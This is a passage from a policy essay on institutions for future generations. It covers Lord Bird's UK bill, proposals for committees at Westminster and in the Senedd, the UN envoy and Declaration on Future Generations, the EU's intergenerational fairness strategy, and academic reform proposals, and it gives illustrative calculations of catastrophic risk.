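The cross-party group stopped because one employee was unavailable, not because a minister tried to close it. For an institution with too little power to trouble ministers, reliable funding for staff matters more than political opposition. Finland's committee and Singapore's centre have permanent, publicly funded staff, so their work does not stop when one person leaves.

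### Lord Bird's bill

The group also helped John Bird, one of its co-chairs, draft a Future Generations Bill for the whole UK. Bird founded *The Big Issue*, a magazine sold by homeless people, and is an independent member of the House of Lords. He had been homeless, and his interest in future generations grew out of his concern about poverty, which he thinks governments could prevent if they planned further ahead.

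The 2021 version, UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]*, broadly follows the Welsh Act. The public would help choose national well-being goals, and public bodies would set objectives to meet them. A public body proposing a change in spending, tax or policy would have to publish an assessment of the effects over at least 25 years, or explain why it did not need one. If the assessment showed harm to the body's objectives, the body would have to say how it would reduce that harm.

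Bird wanted stronger enforcement than Wales has. His bill would create a Future Generations Commission that could investigate public bodies and apply to the courts, and it would impose a duty to follow the commission's recommendations. It would also create a joint committee of both Houses, which Jones and colleagues had recommended for the longer term. They had advised starting without substantive powers, whereas Bird asked for both the powers and the committee from the start.

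The bill addresses technological catastrophe through general language about risk. Public bodies would have to take account of the need to "forecast and manage emerging risks", which is not among the five Welsh ways of working. The government would also publish a "futures and forecasting report" covering at least the next 25 years. According to Bird (2021), in *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes*, this report would improve the country's preparedness for "existential risk". He pointed out that the National Risk Register then looked only two years ahead.

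A one-in-a-thousand annual risk adds up to about 0.2 per cent over two years, but about 2.5 per cent over 25.

*Concerns with the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* argues that the bill itself should name existential risks, because explanatory notes have little legal weight. It also quotes the clause on the futures report, which covers "high-impact, low-probability risks" and requires each department's plans to prevent, manage and prepare for the risks identified. This wording would clearly include an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI. Naming these risks would make them harder to overlook, but the clause already requires more detailed plans than Finland's report on the future provides.

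The bill's more serious weakness is that it covers only public bodies. According to Bird's notes, a private company would have duties only when carrying out public functions, such as managing government property, so a company that developed AI models or ran a commercial virus laboratory would have none. Public bodies would also not have to publish assessments of changes made for defence or national security, so the public might never learn how the government had weighed the dangers of military research.

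Supporters sometimes used "existential risk" loosely, too. A PoliticsHome article applied the term to irreversible global warming, poverty and runaway technology. Poverty, though terrible, does not threaten human extinction. A committee that treated all three as the same kind of risk would struggle to set priorities.

### Why the bill stalled

Bird introduced at least four versions of the bill. The first, introduced in October 2019 (UK Parliament, 2019), lapsed when Parliament was dissolved for the general election. Hilton reports that Labour and the Greens both promised a future generations bill in that election, but neither won.

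The Lords held the main debate on the bill's second version on 13 March 2020. UK Parliament's *Lords debates Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* lists the topics as the proposed commissioner, the Welsh Act and the net zero carbon target. Bird then put the campaign on hold to help *The Big Issue* and homeless people through the Covid-19 pandemic. The bill had gone no further when the session ended, as Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2019-21* records.

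The third version of the bill made the most progress. Lord Watson, a Labour peer quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022), recalled that 36 members had spoken in its main debate and nearly all had welcomed its aim. In November 2021, the Lords skipped the committee stage, in which members examine a bill line by line. Parallel Parliament's *All 3 Lord Bird contributions to the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* dates the final Lords debate to 4 February 2022. The bill reached the Commons four days later, where Simon Fell, a Conservative MP, sponsored it, according to UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022).

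By then the session had less than three months to run. This was a private member's bill, meaning its sponsor was not a minister. Such bills compete for a few Fridays in the Commons each session and rarely become law unless the government supports them or at least allows them time. Bird's bill lapsed again. He introduced a fourth version, which was still in the Lords in July 2022 (UK Parliament, 2022) and fell at the end of that session.

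The friendly reception in the Lords is therefore weak evidence of political support. It is easy to welcome the aim of a bill that will probably not become law, and without a committee stage, nobody had to examine in detail what it would mean for a commission to take a government department to court. The bill's failure is also weak evidence about the dilemma that Jones and colleagues describe, because a milder bill would have been just as short of time, though a government might have been more willing to adopt it.

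### The campaign at Westminster in 2026

Recent campaigns have focused on a committee, which is easier to create than a commission because Parliament can do it by changing its own rules. The proposal gained some authority in 2024, when the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees, suggested a Committee for the Future in a report on national strategy. School of International Futures' *Politicians, Future Generations and protecting Democracy*, by one of the committee's advisers, describes the report, which also recommended an annual report on long-term trends and assessments of how policies affect different generations. The committee published its report just before Parliament dissolved for the general election, leaving a new government and a new House of Commons to respond.

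On 17 March 2026 politicians and campaigners met at the House of Commons to revive the idea of a parliamentary committee. Davies-Tyrie, Singh and Zuzarte Tully (2026), in *Why long-term national strategy is mission-critical for British democracy*, describe a coalition of over twenty civil society organisations and argue that a committee could examine the government's strategy across departments and carry on from one election to the next. They thought the meeting showed that Parliament could set one up "within the year".

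People campaigning for the committee made that forecast. They report cross-party support but no promise from the government or from those who control the Commons timetable. They also list setting up an APPG as a next step, although Hilton says the APPG for Future Generations had been active again since November. Either the campaigners wanted a different group or the revived one was still little known.

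Technology hardly features in the campaign. Davies-Tyrie and colleagues write about housing, health care, ecosystems, climate, ageing and security. The UK Youth Climate Coalition, which attended the meeting, surveyed young people in its networks about the problems that long-term planning could solve. According to its *Giving Youth a Voice in Our Future* (2026), the most common answers concerned energy and the environment, health and public services, housing and infrastructure, migration and peace, and the economy. None of its examples concerned AI or engineered pathogens, though a climate organisation's survey was likely to favour environmental concerns.

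The coalition supports a committee on condition that young people help to design it and take part in its work. Their involvement would give the committee supporters who could object if Parliament tried to abolish it. It might also lead the committee to focus on the next few decades, since people in their twenties care about rents and wages. The committee could easily spend years on housing and pensions before it considered pandemics, unless its remit explicitly mentioned technological catastrophe, as Jones and colleagues recommended.

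### The Senedd's answer

Derek Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, began pressing for a committee in February 2026, before the Senedd election. The Senedd was about to grow, and he saw a chance to change how it worked. He set out the details in May in *A Senedd for Future Generations* (2026).

Walker's proposed committee would scrutinise bills, public spending and the First Minister with the long term in mind. It would publish advice on bills, propose amendments and monitor how public bodies apply the Well-being of Future Generations Act. It could also hold inquiries into "emerging risks and opportunities" and commission studies of future technologies. Walker lists technological disruption among the challenges that existing committees do not cover neatly, so AI has a clearer place in his proposal than in the Westminster campaign.

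He proposed to advise the committee, much as the Auditor General advises the Public Accounts Committee. The new committee would also scrutinise his work, and he would step aside when it did. He suggested that the chairs of the other committees, or the Senedd's presiding officer, might lead it, with the committee chairs taking turns. Rotating the chair would spread interest in the subject, but a chair who served only six or twelve months would have little time to learn about AI or biology.

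Walker also wanted groups of randomly selected citizens to take part, and cited a Carnegie UK survey in which 77 per cent of the Senedd members questioned were open to working with such groups. He noted that interest abroad is growing quickly, from 26 countries at the first world summit of parliamentary committees of the future in 2022 to more than 70 parliaments in 2025.

The new Senedd did not adopt his proposal. In June its members approved 13 committees, one more than before, but none is a Committee for the Future (Senedd, 2026). The announcement gives no reasons. Members may have thought the 13 committees could share the work, since one covers climate change, environment, sustainability and rural affairs. But no committee is clearly responsible for technological risk, because the committee for the economy, energy and connectivity has many concerns that are more immediate.

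As a fallback that would not need a new committee, Walker's paper proposed an informal cross-party group on future generations to discuss future risks and hear from experts. Like the Westminster APPG, it would have no formal powers, but his office offered to provide the secretariat so that the group would not have to stop whenever one employee left or a grant ran out.

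## The United Nations and the European Union

A commissioner in Wales or a parliamentary committee in Finland has no authority over a laboratory on another continent. The United Nations (UN) has 193 member states and the European Union (EU) has 27, so a representative of future generations at either could influence policy in more countries than any national office could. The UN Secretary-General proposed a global representative in 2021, but there was no sign of an appointment by November 2026. The EU has a commissioner responsible for fairness between generations, but his work mainly concerns people already alive.

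### Future generations and existential risk in one report

In 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary, member states asked Secretary-General António Guterres for recommendations on their common problems. He responded with *Our Common Agenda* (United Nations, 2021), in which he warned that Covid-19, then still spreading, "may pale in comparison to future challenges" if governments did not learn from their failures.

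Guterres noted that about 10.9 billion people will probably be born this century, more than are alive today, and suggested forums that would act as trustees for future generations. In the next chapter, he wrote that nuclear weapons had given humanity the power to cause its own extinction, and that new technology, climate change and diseases that spread from animals were adding to the danger. His examples of possible future risks included a biological attack and "technological or scientific developments gone awry". He wanted governments to act before they had agreed on definitions, because preparing for such risks costs far less than failing to.

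He made six proposals on these two subjects:

- A Special Envoy for Future Generations would represent the people born over the coming century and promote long-term thinking across the UN.
- A Futures Lab would assess how major policies might affect the future and report regularly on catastrophic risks.
- A Declaration on Future Generations would specify governments' duties and create a way to monitor how they deal with long-term problems.
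- The Trusteeship Council, a main organ of the UN that oversaw decolonisation and has been inactive since 1994, would become a forum acting for later generations.
- A Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report would go to member states every five years.
- An Emergency Platform would bring together governments, companies and experts whenever a global crisis became large enough. It would not be a permanent body.

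The Futures Lab and the revived council would have linked the representation of future generations with work on global risks. The lab would have supported both the envoy and the risk report, and the council could have both advised on global risks and acted for people not yet born. In 1987 the Brundtland commission had proposed a risk programme and an ombudsman, but as separate measures.

Like Finland's scenarios, Guterres's plans for catastrophe were better suited to general preparation than to prevention. He wanted measures that would work for any type of crisis, since nobody knows which will come next. The Emergency Platform would start only once a crisis had begun. It might help contain a pandemic in its first weeks, but it could do little about a disaster that killed everyone quickly.

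### What the member states agreed to

In September 2024, world leaders adopted the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), the last two as annexes to the Pact. In its opening lines, they wrote that they faced "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make", so Guterres's language of existential risk remained after three years of diplomacy.

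The institutions Guterres proposed did less well in the Pact. Under the headings of its 56 actions, states promise a stronger response to "complex global shocks", the subject of his Emergency Platform, and address the misuse of new technologies. No heading mentions the Trusteeship Council or a regular report on global risks, although a Secretary-General could publish such a report without a vote by states. Guterres had also called for global biosecurity, which has no heading of its own, though one on disarmament would include the existing ban on biological weapons.

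The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) does not mention extinction, pandemics, nuclear weapons or AI. It defines future generations as those "that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet", which assumes that there will be people to inherit it.

Leaders endorsed the "responsible and ethical use" of technology as a principle and pledged to "harness the benefits of existing, new and emerging technologies and mitigate the associated risks". That pledge would cover engineered pathogens and dangerous AI models. But most of the detail is about sharing technology more fairly between rich and poor countries, including by transferring it on agreed terms. Poorer countries have good reason to want this, and for most technologies it does no harm. For the few tools that make it easier to build a pathogen, wider access would also increase the risk, and the declaration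 contains no guidance on how to weigh the benefits of access against that risk.

Earlier drafts of the United Nations' declaration on future generations were stronger than the final text. The *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations*, written by the diplomats leading the talks and published in March 2024, referred to the "rights" of future generations to thrive, which the final text changed to their "opportunity" to thrive. The draft also called for "safe, secure and trustworthy technology". The *Declaration on Future Generations Rev2* added "ethical" to that list, and the final text kept only "ethical". The *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations* still included a pledge to seek a world without nuclear weapons, but negotiators removed it before the summit.

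Some of this wording survived elsewhere. The digital compact refers to safe and trustworthy AI, and the Pact has an action on a world free of nuclear weapons. Negotiators may have wanted to avoid repetition. Even so, anyone who later invokes the declaration on behalf of future generations will find little in it about the dangers that could prevent those generations from being born.

The provisions for carrying out the declaration also became weaker. The March draft included an option to "encourage" the Secretary-General to appoint a special envoy. In the final text, states only "take note" of his proposal, and in UN usage the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The support for the envoy that the United Nations University reported after the summit was therefore weaker than it sounded. Another option was an annual forum on future generations, but states agreed instead to hold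 one high-level meeting in the General Assembly session that begins in 2028, and asked the Secretary-General to report to it on progress.

### An envoy without a budget

*A Voice and Forum for Future Generations in the United Nations* (Hale, Chalali and Salinas Leyva, 2024) pointed out before the summit that the Secretary-General could appoint an envoy without member states' approval. But he needed money, and member states control the budget.

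The UN Secretary-General at first seemed to be moving quickly to appoint an envoy for future generations. On 7 October 2024, two weeks after the Summit of the Future, his office announced the plan at a conference in Hamburg. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026), a review of progress by a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, quotes a senior UN official as promising an appointment "in the coming weeks". In June 2025 the member states' budget committee refused to create the post, and the proposed budget for 2026 left it out.

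A United Nations progress tracker lists the envoy's terms of reference and budget proposal as complete but does not set out the duties. The declaration gives the envoy one general task, to support the declaration's implementation. The earlier proposals give more detail but may differ from the official terms.

Hale and colleagues wanted an envoy to help governments apply the declaration, bring together the national bodies that work on future generations, and publish regular reviews of progress. The envoy would also consult specialists about major risks and report on UN decisions that neglected later generations. Adam Day of the United Nations University was bolder, expecting the envoy to name and shame those who failed to consider future people. He included AI and synthetic biology among the long-term risks the UN would have to address. He also listed the board meetings of large technology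 firms among the places where future generations need representation, though he admitted that one envoy could not cover them all.

None of these versions includes a power to compel anyone, so the envoy would have been weaker than the Welsh commissioner, who can at least require a public body to take part in a review. States still would not fund the post, so its lack of power did not protect it either.

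The UN's finances explain much of the delay in appointing a special envoy. Guterres launched a reform programme called UN80 in 2025. Day writes in the United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* that the main pressure behind the programme was the need to cut spending by 20 per cent after the United States withdrew funding. It is hard to create a new senior post while dismissing existing staff. The tracker also lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the reforms and the financial situation.

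Money may not be the whole explanation, though. The School of International Futures (SOIF), which campaigns for the envoy, says philanthropists are willing to fund the post. In September 2025, more than 70 organisations and 150 individuals signed an open letter asking for an appointment that year. If the offer of private money is real, either the UN did not want an envoy who depended on donors, which would be a reasonable worry, or enough states disliked the idea itself. The change from "encourage" to "take note" came a year before the budget committee's refusal, which suggests some reluctance unrelated to the cuts.

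Day argues that an envoy would help with the cuts. Over decades, states have given the UN thousands of tasks without agreeing on a way to choose between them. An envoy could ask which tasks matter most for later generations and warn when a saving now would cost more later. For example, scaling back disaster response saves money immediately, but the cost of disasters keeps rising. This is a good argument for having someone do the work, but an envoy who told governments which of their favourite programmes to close would quickly make enemies, as Israel's commissioner did by commenting on bills. Day also concedes that an envoy could not influence the budget directly.

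The General Assembly adopted new rules in March 2026 on how states create and review the UN's tasks, but Tilbury found that this had not cleared the way for an appointment to the post, which was still empty in August. Guterres's second term ends in December 2026. Goldberg's *Can the Next UN Secretary-General Restore the UN's Role as a Peacemaker?* reported in late October that seven candidates were competing to succeed him, all of whom had made peacemaking a priority. His successor could revive the idea, as Guterres revived his predecessor's 2013 proposal, but there is little reason to expect it to be the new Secretary-General's first priority.

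### The officials who remain

Some of the work has continued without an envoy. Guterres's office is responsible for a network of "focal points" for future generations, with a designated contact in each UN body. According to the United Nations, the network was due to be set up by the end of June 2026 and to hold its first meeting early that year, with written guidance on applying the declaration. Tilbury still called the network "incoming" in August, so it may be late.

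The network costs little and could be quite useful for addressing technological risk. A contact at the World Health Organization already works among people who understand pandemics, whereas an envoy would have to hire them. But contacts usually have another job, and their managers decide how much time they can spare. The network also has no public spokesperson. If the World Health Organization neglected engineered pathogens, its contact could raise the matter at a meeting but would be unlikely to criticise the organisation in the press.

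The UN Futures Lab is a network that helps UN bodies practise foresight. Jamaica and the Netherlands, which led the negotiations on the Declaration on Future Generations, have formed a Group of Friends of Future Generations to press other governments to carry it out. The group matters because only member states can release money for the envoy for future generations.

### A separate path for AI

In 2021 Guterres suggested that a Global Digital Compact might promote the regulation of AI in line with "shared global values". The compact that states adopted in 2024 has five objectives, and the last is to improve the international governance of AI.

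*UN General Assembly approves blueprint to foster global unity* (Africanews, 2024) describes the blueprint's two main commitments on AI. States would establish an independent scientific panel to improve understanding of AI's risks and opportunities, and the UN would begin a global dialogue on governing AI with everyone who has a major part in it. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025.

Neither commitment includes a duty to future generations. The panel must inform and the dialogue must bring people together, but both can do so while considering only people now alive. The compact also applies only to the "non-military domain", so it does not cover AI in weapons. States addressed military AI elsewhere in the Pact, which lists talks on autonomous weapons and continued assessment of the risks of military AI. The mandate of Israel's commissioner had a similar gap. This gap is large because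 armed forces may have strong reasons to use powerful systems before anyone has shown them to be safe.

Keeping AI policy separate from policy on future generations probably does little harm in the short term, because scientists can warn about dangers to people now alive without claiming to represent anyone. States also agreed to create an AI panel, but refused to fund an envoy for future generations.

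The separation matters more for risks that are unlikely in any one year or that take decades to cause harm. Governments that ask a panel about AI will want to know about jobs, disinformation and economic growth. Someone has to insist on asking whether AI could permanently end human control over the future, and how likely that is. An envoy could have asked the panel this publicly every year. Any scientist on the panel may now raise the question, but nobody is responsible for doing so.

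### The EU's commissioner and strategy

Glenn Micallef, the EU's commissioner for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport, has a very different role from the Welsh commissioner, whom other countries often take as a model. He belongs to the European Commission, the executive that proposes EU laws, and is more like a minister than a watchdog. He can influence a law while his colleagues are still drafting it, earlier than any of the national representatives could. But he shares responsibility for the Commission's decisions, so he can hardly campaign against them as Derek Walker, the Welsh commissioner, campaigns against the Welsh Government's decisions.

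On 4 March 2026 the Commission adopted its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness, which it presented as a contribution to the Pact for the Future. Tilbury describes three parts:

1. "Fair Policymaking" promises more foresight, assessments of how policies will affect different generations, and consultation with the people affected. It also makes the "Youth Check", which examines how major proposals would affect young people, part of the Commission's formal rules for preparing laws.
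2. "Fair Opportunities" covers education, work, housing and health care, along with the effects of wealth and inheritance tax.
3. "Fair Places" is about regions in decline, where people have worse prospects than in a thriving city.

The Commission also plans an index to measure inequality between generations, and will report on progress in early 2028.

Tilbury does not mention catastrophic technology in her account of the strategy. Her summary is short and may omit a passage on it, but her work advising the Commission on education includes AI, so she would probably have mentioned a major commitment. If the strategy does leave the subject out, the commissioner for later generations has no particular part in the EU's work on dangerous AI, which it regulates through separate legislation.

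The idea of fairness may be partly responsible. Fairness between generations is mostly about how to divide homes, money and public debt between older and younger people, or between the living and their descendants. Extinction would leave no descendants to share with. A strategy built around fairness therefore leads officials towards pensions and rents, even if they care about the distant future. Combining future generations with youth policy has a similar effect, because an official responsible for both young people and future generations will hear only from young people.

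The new rules for preparing laws could still be useful. If the Commission proposed relaxing its rules on genetic engineering, for example, officials could count a serious accident among the long-term effects they assess. The Youth Check would be a poor substitute because it focuses on effects on young people, and a pandemic threatens everyone.

Tilbury contrasts the UN's delay with the speed of the EU, whose Commission produced its strategy within eighteen months of the summit. The comparison is a little unfair to the UN, because the Commission was writing a plan for its own work, whereas the envoy needed money from governments that were already cutting the UN's budget. The Commission will write its own progress report, which is a weak form of accountability.

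### Worldwide reach and very little power

The UN's great advantage is its reach. States are tempted to wait for one another to act, and a national commissioner can do little about that. A UN envoy could do more by publishing a comparison of how every government regulates the same kind of experiment. Governments dislike coming last in such comparisons, and those that had acted could use the results to press the rest. Hale and colleagues' plan for regular reviews would allow such a comparison if the envoy chose technological risk as a subject.

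The mandate would also permit it, because the declaration's pledge on the risks of emerging technologies is broad enough. Getting information would be harder. Under the declaration, the UN supports states "upon their request", and no provision obliges a government or company to show an envoy its files. The envoy would have to rely on published research, volunteers and whatever governments chose to share. That might be enough to compare national laws, which are public, but the envoy would not learn from it what an AI developer had found in its own tests.

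Micallef is better placed to get information, because he can ask his colleagues in the Commission who deal with AI companies what they know. He also takes part in proposing laws that bind companies, including foreign ones that want to sell in the EU. No other official for future generations has had such direct access to that kind of power. To use it against catastrophic risk, he would have to persuade the commissioners in charge of technology and health to let him work on their subjects, and his present strategy gives him little reason to try.

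Neither arrangement is secure. A new Secretary-General could drop the envoy before anyone is appointed, and the next Commission president could reassign or drop Micallef's subject. The UN's review and the EU's progress report are both due in 2028, partly by design. Member states could use the UN review meeting to add catastrophic technology to the declaration's programme of work, perhaps by asking the AI panel to report on risks to later generations. This would require little money and no new post, but a government would have to be willing to propose it.

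## Proposals for stronger representation

No surviving institution for future generations can stop a government from taking risks with the future. Philosophers and risk researchers have proposed some that could, and others that would at least make those risks harder to ignore. The proposals range from requiring ministers to publish a plan to giving a dozen randomly chosen citizens a veto.

### Making ministers explain themselves

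Caney, in *Political Institutions for the Future*, starts from Finland's Committee for the Future and adds to it. His package has five parts:

1. Each new government publishes a Manifesto for the Future, setting out how it will deal with long-term social, economic and environmental trends.
2. A parliamentary Committee for the Future examines every policy. It can summon the Prime Minister, other ministers and civil servants.
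3. On a regular Visions for the Future Day, the government and the opposition defend their long-term plans in public.
4. An independent Council for the Future reports on long-term trends and on the likely effects of present policies and their alternatives. Professional associations in the sciences and humanities choose its members.
5. Government departments and the council adopt long-term performance indicators and judge results over long periods, instead of every year or every three years.

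Caney's package leaves politicians in charge and relies on their wish not to look unprepared. It includes no representatives for future people. He matches its parts to the causes of short-termism. For example, people tend to put off a task until they have a specific plan for it, so the manifesto requires ministers to write one. He also cites research in which asking people about their intentions changed what they did. However, those experiments studied individuals' own behaviour, and a cabinet can answer a question about 2060 vaguely.

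Others would give votes or seats to people they expect to be far-sighted. Thomas Wells would give charities, campaign groups and think tanks about 10 per cent of the vote, and Kristian Ekeli would reserve 5 per cent of parliamentary seats for representatives of future generations. Like Thompson, Caney thinks such numbers are arbitrary, and he sees no reason to think campaign groups are less short-sighted than anyone else. His own proposals avoid the problem by giving nobody new the power to make laws. They would make it hard for one party to hide a long-term problem, but would do less when all the parties preferred not to discuss it.

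Ignorance is a particular problem with technology. Caney quotes David Collingridge, who observed in 1980 that people cannot foresee the need to change a technology while change is still easy, and that by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. The Council for the Future would therefore have to warn about a dangerous technology while the evidence was still weak, and ministers could reasonably reply that the Council was guessing.

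Caney calls his package "clearly politically accessible", which is fair for most of it, since Finland already does something similar. His proposal to examine every policy is more demanding, as Israel's commissioner found when he commented on bills.

*Longtermist Institutional Reform*, by the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill, proposes research institutes inside government that resemble Caney's council. John and MacAskill argue for longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The institutes would choose their own subjects, and professional associations might appoint the researchers so that ministers could not pick friendly ones. The legislature might have to read the reports and reply.

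John and MacAskill's best evidence comes from the United States, where the Office of Technology Assessment produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 survey, 91 per cent of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful, and according to one analysis, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. John and MacAskill expect moderate reforms to survive a change of government better than powerful ones, but Congress abolished this office even though it could only advise.

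Letting professional associations choose the researchers would protect the institutes from political influence but leave them open to influence from the professions. An association of virologists, for example, would know who understood dangerous viruses, but many of its members would depend on grants to study those viruses.

### Posterity impact assessments

A posterity impact assessment is a required statement of how a bill or policy would affect future generations. Dennis Thompson's version covers only the democratic capacities of later citizens. John and MacAskill want one for every bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. They model it on the environmental impact assessment, in which a developer predicts the damage a project will do, commits to reducing it, and may be legally liable if it fails to do so.

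Parliament could require an assessment of every proposal's effects on future generations, as Lord Bird's bill did, or require one only when a minority of legislators or a court asked for it. Enforcement could be "soft", relying on legislators' embarrassment at proposing a harmful bill, or "hard". Under hard enforcement, legislators might have to pay an insurance premium to cover the damage they expected, with any long-term benefits counting in their favour. John and MacAskill would count effects however far in the future they occur, and would give harm in a distant century the same weight as harm today.

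To assess a catastrophic risk, someone has to add up many small yearly chances. If the chance in any one year is p, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

(1 − p)^n is the chance of getting through all n years safely. The formula assumes that p stays the same each year and that the outcome in one year does not affect the next.

Consider an invented bill that would relax the rules for laboratories that alter dangerous viruses. Its supporters expect the research to save 500,000 lives over 30 years. An assessor estimates that the bill would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent for those 30 years:

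- Without the bill: 1 − 0.9990^30 ≈ 2.96 per cent
- With the bill: 1 − 0.9988^30 ≈ 3.54 per cent

The bill raises the chance of the catastrophe by about 0.58 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, the expected loss from this increase is about 4.6 million lives, roughly nine times the number the research would save. On these figures, Parliament should reject the bill.

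Other assessors might disagree about the yearly figures. All of those below are invented too.

| Assessor | Yearly chance without the bill | Yearly chance with the bill | Change over 30 years | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.58 points | 4.6 million more |
| Sceptical researcher | 0.001% | 0.0012% | +0.006 points | 48,000 more |
| Laboratory director | 0.10% | 0.09% | −0.29 points | 2.3 million fewer |

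The sceptic agrees that the bill would raise the risk by a fifth, but starts from a risk a hundred times smaller, so the bill passes easily. The laboratory director thinks better vaccines would outweigh the danger of accidents, so she considers the bill a safety measure. The formula is the same in all three cases, so the verdict depends on whose estimates are used.

Experts disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* contrasts the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10 per cent with the researcher Ben Garfinkel's estimate of between 0.1 and 1 per cent. Both predate today's AI models, but more recent estimates may not agree any better.

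The designers rely mainly on the opposing party's scrutiny to guard against a biased assessment. This may expose a careless argument, but a sponsor who could choose the assessor would still have a large advantage. An independent institute would be a better source for the yearly figures. It could also publish the level of added risk at which the verdict changes. In the example, the expected deaths equal the lives saved if the bill adds about 0.002 percentage points to the yearly risk. The safety researcher's estimate is about ten times that figure, and the sceptic's is about a tenth of it. Members of parliament could then debate whether the bill was likely to exceed the threshold, which is easier than agreeing on an exact probability.

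The length of the assessment period also matters. Founders Pledge calculates that with a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 per cent, humanity has less than a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years, so a 30-year assessment leaves out most of the danger. But an assessment with no end date counts everyone who might ever live, which magnifies the effect of any error in the yearly figures. Suppose that one in a hundred of these catastrophes led to extinction and so prevented 10 trillion later lives. Even the sceptic's tiny added risk would then mean an expected loss of about 6 million lives, and the bill would fail. The laboratory director could use the same 10 trillion lives to justify almost any research that she believed made extinction slightly less likely.

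Assessments are probably the easiest of these reforms to adopt, because governments already use similar ones for the environment. They may also be easy to ignore. In *Guardians of the Future*, Read (2012) doubts that Britain's equality impact assessments have achieved much, and blames a lack of enforcement.

### An assembly, a veto and a second chamber

Several of the stronger proposals use random selection, as courts do for juries. John and MacAskill's "futures assembly" would have 50 to 250 citizens, serving full-time for about two years on a salary similar to a legislator's. They would choose their own subjects, question experts and advise the national government on behalf of future generations. The government could reject the advice, but John and MacAskill think rejecting it would hurt the government's reputation, because the assembly would resemble the public.

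John and MacAskill expect that choosing assembly members by lottery would remove most of the pressure from elections, parties and donors. A large assembly is harder to corrupt than a small one, and a two-year term is long enough for members to learn the work but short enough to limit the influence of lobbyists. Members would still be living people with jobs and families to return to, but John and MacAskill believe that an explicit duty to future generations would make them look further ahead than they usually do.

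Rupert Read, a philosopher and former Green councillor, wants citizens chosen by lot to have far more power. He admired Hungary's ombudsman but noted that the office could do little about harmful laws. His proposed Guardians of Future Generations would form a third house of the UK Parliament. He suggests 12 Guardians, as on a jury, but would consider any number from about 7 to 144. They would serve a single term of five to eight years after almost a year of training. Every voter would be eligible but could opt out.

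The guardians could veto all or part of a new law if it threatened the basic needs of future people. They could also block the repeal of an existing law and force a review of laws already in place. Read considers letting them propose laws too. To keep their workload manageable, a small share of the upper house might have to flag a bill before the guardians could examine it. Judges could intervene if the guardians broke their procedures or exceeded their remit, but could not overrule them simply for making a bad decision. Read would still allow appeals to the European Court of Human Rights.

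His draft oath would commit the guardians to ensuring that nothing done in the UK hurts future people "or prevents them from being". The last clause covers extinction, so a guardian could cite it against a law that made a deadly pandemic more likely. But the veto would apply only to laws and, in one version of the proposal, major administrative decisions. The guardians would need the power to propose laws, which is optional in the proposal, to act on a dangerous technology that Parliament had never regulated.

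To prevent capture, Read proposes that the guardians usually deliberate in public and hold no private meetings with business people. He also worries that their expert staff could become too powerful, which is a reasonable fear when 12 guardians new to the subject have to judge a bill on virology.

A group of 12 can also differ greatly from the public. If 40 per cent of citizens hold a view, the chance that most of the guardians chosen will share it is about 16 per cent with 12 guardians, but less than 1 per cent with 144. The real gap could be wider, because people willing to leave their jobs for five years or more may not be typical. A larger house would suit a veto better, even if it looked less like a jury.

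Read limits the guardians to considering future people's basic needs. He expects the guardians to care most about the generations they can imagine, and less about people further away, whose needs they cannot know. People two million years from now, he writes, "will mostly have to look after themselves". John and MacAskill would disagree, since they think people in distant centuries count equally. The disagreement matters less for extinction, because protecting the next few generations from it also protects all the later ones.

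The proposal for guardians is weakest on political feasibility. Positive News' *New think tank proposes ‘super-jury’ to protect future generations* reports that a Green, a Liberal Democrat and a Labour MP attended the launch in January 2012, and according to Hanton (2012) they were enthusiastic about constitutional change. But speaking at the launch did not commit them to giving up any power. Jones and colleagues doubted that such a house would last.

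Read knew that his proposal sounded utopian. He suggested starting with local guardians to oversee council decisions such as planning, then creating national ones about seven years later. He also argued that campaigners for the Genocide Convention had demanded what they wanted and got it. The comparison is not very encouraging, because governments could sign that treaty without letting anyone veto their ordinary laws. The local trial is the better idea, because it would show how guardians behave before they could block a national budget.

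John and MacAskill's most ambitious proposal is an upper house for future generations. Either house could propose a law, but both would have to pass it. Most members would be drawn by lottery from voters, and some from experts in different fields. Their only constitutional duty would be to set and pursue long-term targets, in consultation with an independent research body.

The members' pensions would give them a personal reason to do this well. Decades later, either officials would set the pensions according to whether the country had met the targets, or the upper house of the time would decide what its predecessors deserved. Members of that house would know that a later one would judge them too, including on how they had judged others. John and MacAskill suggest an age limit so that members would probably live to collect their pensions.

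Basing house members' pensions on later outcomes could work for a target such as clean water, which officials can measure, but it works badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent and a careless house doubles it. The chance of avoiding one for 30 years falls only from about 97 to about 94 per cent, so careless members would probably collect the same pensions as careful ones. A later house could instead base pensions on estimates of the risk members had taken, but someone would have to make those estimates.

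John and MacAskill call the chamber speculative and do not expect any country to adopt it soon. They accept that powerful offices have not lasted, and hope that moderate reforms will make stronger ones acceptable over decades or centuries. That may be too slow to address a risk from AI or synthetic biology that arises within the next few years.

### What trials have shown

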